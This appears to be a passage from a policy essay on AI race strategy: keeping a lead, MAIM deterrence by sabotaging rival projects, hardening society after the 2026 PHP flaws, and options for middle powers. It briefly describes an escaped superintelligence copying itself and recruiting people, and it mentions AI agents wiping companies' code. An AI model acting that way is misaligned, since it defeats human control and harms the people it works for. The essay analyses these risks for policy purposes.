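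The case for a lead also depends on the assumption that a rival would otherwise win. Rendall and colleagues think China does not yet appear set on racing to superintelligence. If so, an American race to get there first could create the competitor it was meant to beat. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models the possibility of a "safe loss", in which the rival wins but the loser comes to no harm. A government has less reason to race if it thinks a safe loss is likely.

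The lead would do the most good if the leader used it to slow down. So far, the American government has instead promised to remove regulatory barriers so that it can win the AI race.

### Threatening to sabotage a rival

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, proposes a form of deterrence. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang is now Meta's AI chief. They expect that a great power would sabotage a rival's AI project if it could let the rival disarm them, and that if every power knows this, none will make an open bid for dominance. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War's "mutual assured destruction".

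The two threats work at different moments. Nuclear deterrence threatens punishment after an attack. Let V be what a state gains from a successful first strike, π the chance that the strike disarms the enemy, D the damage from retaliation if it doesn't, and I the cost of attacking. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) shows that striking pays only if

V > (I + (1 − π)D) ÷ π

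With I = 1 and D = 100, a strike that has a 10 per cent chance of success is worth making only if V is above 910. At 90 per cent, a V of just over 12 is enough. A secure arsenal deters a strike by keeping π, the chance of success, low. The loser of a race to superintelligence may be unable to retaliate afterwards, so the threat has to take effect before the winner finishes.

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes escalating forms of sabotage, from cyberattacks and corrupting a model in training to destroying data centres or the factories that supply them. Under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), governments would also leave themselves open to such sabotage. They would tell one another what would provoke an attack, put data centres far from cities, allow some inspection and avoid fortifying their projects. The United States and the Soviet Union accepted a similar vulnerability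 in 1972, when they limited missile defences so that each could still retaliate.

Critics doubt that governments could tell when to act. Jason Ross Arnold's *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) warns that a state might miss a real breakthrough or attack a harmless project. Spies can count chips and data centres, but in January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American officials with a strong model that needed much less equipment than its American rivals.

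False alarms could be common even with good intelligence. If a rival has a 5 per cent chance of running a dangerous project, and spies detect such a project 80 per cent of the time but also raise a false alarm 10 per cent of the time when there is none, then about seven in ten alarms will be false.

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, argue that the clearest line to watch is "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do all the research on their successors. They expect this to take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave time to interfere. They also think a line can be somewhat vague, as in nuclear deterrence, where no one has tested exactly how large a cyberattack on American infrastructure would bring a nuclear response.

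That line may be harder to detect than a missile launch. AI is taking over research gradually, and the last human researchers might drop out over many months. Wildeford and Delaney call this salami slicing, since no single step seems worth a war. Satellites would not show when the line was crossed either, since even at Horinger they could not reveal what the chips were doing.

Closer inspection would help, but it may also lead developers to take more risks with safety. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* cites earlier modelling by Stuart Armstrong and colleagues in which this happens when developers know too much about one another's progress.

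The critics worry about escalation as much as detection. Wildeford and Delaney note that the 2018 American nuclear review allowed a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack, so a Chinese leader might decide it was safer to accept an American lead than to sabotage it. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine the United States or China going to war over a nuclear-armed rival's seemingly harmless research, although either might take the risk if it saw a recursion under way. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the race itself causes these tensions and that agreed steps make them easier to manage. They compare MAIM to American action against Iran's nuclear programme. But the 2025 attacks ended continuous monitoring of Iran's sites, and MAIM depends on each side being able to watch the other.

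A government could also try to hide its project. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that today's leading data centres are too large and too hot to put underground easily, and that a state which fortified them would fall behind. This is true for now, but it would change if developers could train dangerous systems on a few hundred chips or across many small sites. A government that had lost one data centre to sabotage would have a strong reason to develop these methods.

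### Hardening one's own society

A state can also prepare to withstand harm from AI wherever it comes from. On 21 October 2026 the developers of PHP, the programming language behind an estimated 70 per cent of websites, released emergency fixes for two critical flaws. The Next Web reported in *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (2026) that security researchers had found the flaws in audits with OpenAI and Google models. News of the flaws had leaked early. According to TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026), the BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites because many people feared that attackers with AI would move faster than the repairs.

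The PHP developers wrote one fix for everyone, but each site's owner had to install it. If a country has 500,000 vulnerable sites and half of the remaining owners install the fix each day, about 3,900 sites are still open after a week. An automated attack could try them all in minutes. In this case the defenders seem to have been quick enough. *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (SC Media UK, 2026) reports that by 26 October attackers had broken into decoy servers that a researcher had left vulnerable, but nobody had reported large-scale attacks.

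A government can require its banks, hospitals and power companies to install security fixes within hours, or pay for staff at those that can't afford them, without other countries' consent. Attackers could still work from vulnerable servers abroad, but a site with the fix would be safe from that flaw.

In the RAND paper *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, Jackson (2026) expects damaging incidents to become a normal part of using AI, and compares them to fires that countries can contain if they prepare. AI agents have already wiped companies' code, which does much less harm to a company that keeps a copy the agents can't reach. Power companies and hospitals that can work by hand for a few days would survive an AI-assisted attack, and the same preparations would help in a solar storm. Staff who get a call from a fraudster imitating someone's voice can defeat the fraud by calling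 back on a number they already have. Clean air and stored respirators would slow an engineered outbreak, whether a person or an AI designed the virus.

In *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, Mengesha (2026) argues that companies underinvest in such work because they pay for it while the benefits spread across society, much as grid companies neglect blocking devices for transformers. Mengesha proposes a public register where AI companies, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies would file plans for specified emergencies, so that each would know in advance what the others would do.

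None of Jackson's four scenarios ends in extinction, and hardening would do far less against a superintelligent system that nobody controlled. PHP's developers could fix the flaws because they knew about them, and the flaws stayed the same while they worked. A superintelligent system could look for new weaknesses as fast as people closed old ones, copy itself to computers in unprepared countries and persuade or pay people to help it. The defenders would probably rely on AI too, and might not be able to trust it. Rendall and colleagues think the only chance to stop such a system would be before it became superintelligent. Good defences might give people more time to do so by slowing a weaker system that had escaped.

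Some strategists would make resilience the centre of American policy. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes protecting the AI industry against attack and preparing to counter an adversary's new weapons, instead of trying to win the AI race or restrict its pace. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* combines resilience with mutual restraint, as an alternative to threats of preventive war.

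Protecting the AI industry conflicts with MAIM, which depends on data centres staying vulnerable. A government could try to harden its hospitals and leave its data centres exposed, but a power grid that withstood attack would keep both running.

### What middle powers can do

Most countries can't lead the AI race, and few could sabotage the countries that do. Hardening is the most available option for them, and Jackson thinks it could even give them an advantage. Countries that adopt AI later can learn from the leaders' accidents and don't have huge development costs to recover.

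Jackson illustrates this with a latecomer whose costs from AI accidents and misuse are 5 per cent lower than the leader's. The table uses that percentage with invented amounts. Both countries gain 100 a year from AI, and the latecomer starts three years after the leader. The leader's yearly costs are 90 in the milder case and 102 in the worse one.

| Years since the leader started | Leader, milder case | Latecomer, milder case | Leader, worse case | Latecomer, worse case |
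|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50 | 29 | −10 | 6 |
| 10 | 100 | 102 | −20 | 22 |
| 20 | 200 | 247 | −40 | 53 |

The latecomer overtakes the leader after about ten years in the milder case and is ahead from the start in the worse one. But the example assumes that the latecomer bears no costs during its first three years, while Jackson expects harm to cross borders in the more serious scenarios. In those scenarios, a country without AI of its own would be harmed by other countries' accidents and have no gains to offset the harm.

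Some middle powers also have leverage over the leading AI states. The Netherlands, South Korea and Japan could each slow a dangerous project by withholding equipment or parts for advanced chips, at the risk of American or Chinese retaliation. The European Union can require safety tests of any system sold to its 450 million people. That rule would be much like the one for DNA suppliers, but it would not cover the most advanced systems as long as companies used them only internally.

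Blomquist and colleagues suggest that countries with advanced AI but no part in the rivalry could be "safety entrepreneurs", developing safety methods they have no strategic reason to withhold. Bucknall and colleagues mention joint testing by the British and American AI safety institutes, which shows that a smaller power with good researchers can examine leading models closely. But Britain is an American ally, and Beijing might more readily trust results from a country such as Singapore or Switzerland.

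Poorer countries have fewer of these options. They run much the same software as rich countries but have fewer people to repair it, and they need the fixes, training and emergency equipment before an attack.

### Fewer states, or only more time

Safety research could reduce the number of states that have to agree, perhaps to none, if it produced a method that also made AI better or cheaper. Developers would then adopt it for their own benefit. A method that made AI worse or more expensive would not reduce the number, because every state with a dangerous developer would have to enforce it. It would still make a treaty easier to sign, since governments could accept a safety rule instead of giving up the technology.

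Deterrence can also reduce the number of states that must agree, but only in some cases. If the United States and China agreed to hold back, they could threaten projects in countries without nuclear weapons, without needing those countries to sign. This would work only while the projects were large enough to find, and better chips and training methods would steadily shrink them. If the United States and China sabotaged each other's projects, they would mainly delay them. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) expects any such regime to be temporary for the same technical reasons, though it might leave more time for safety research.

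A single state could gain a lead in advanced AI on its own. To keep the world safe afterwards, it would have to restrain all other states indefinitely or use its strength to get the universal agreement it had hoped to do without; otherwise, it would have gained only a few months.

Hardening defences does not change how many states must act to guard against a system that escapes control, since one developer anywhere could still release it. Against human attackers, hardening helps because an attack then needs a more capable system, which fewer people have. This protects only the countries that have hardened their defences, and they have to keep improving them as cheap systems become more capable.

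The time gained by a lead, a threat or better defences is probably most useful if governments use it for safety research. Even then, a method that works on this year's systems may fail on stronger ones.
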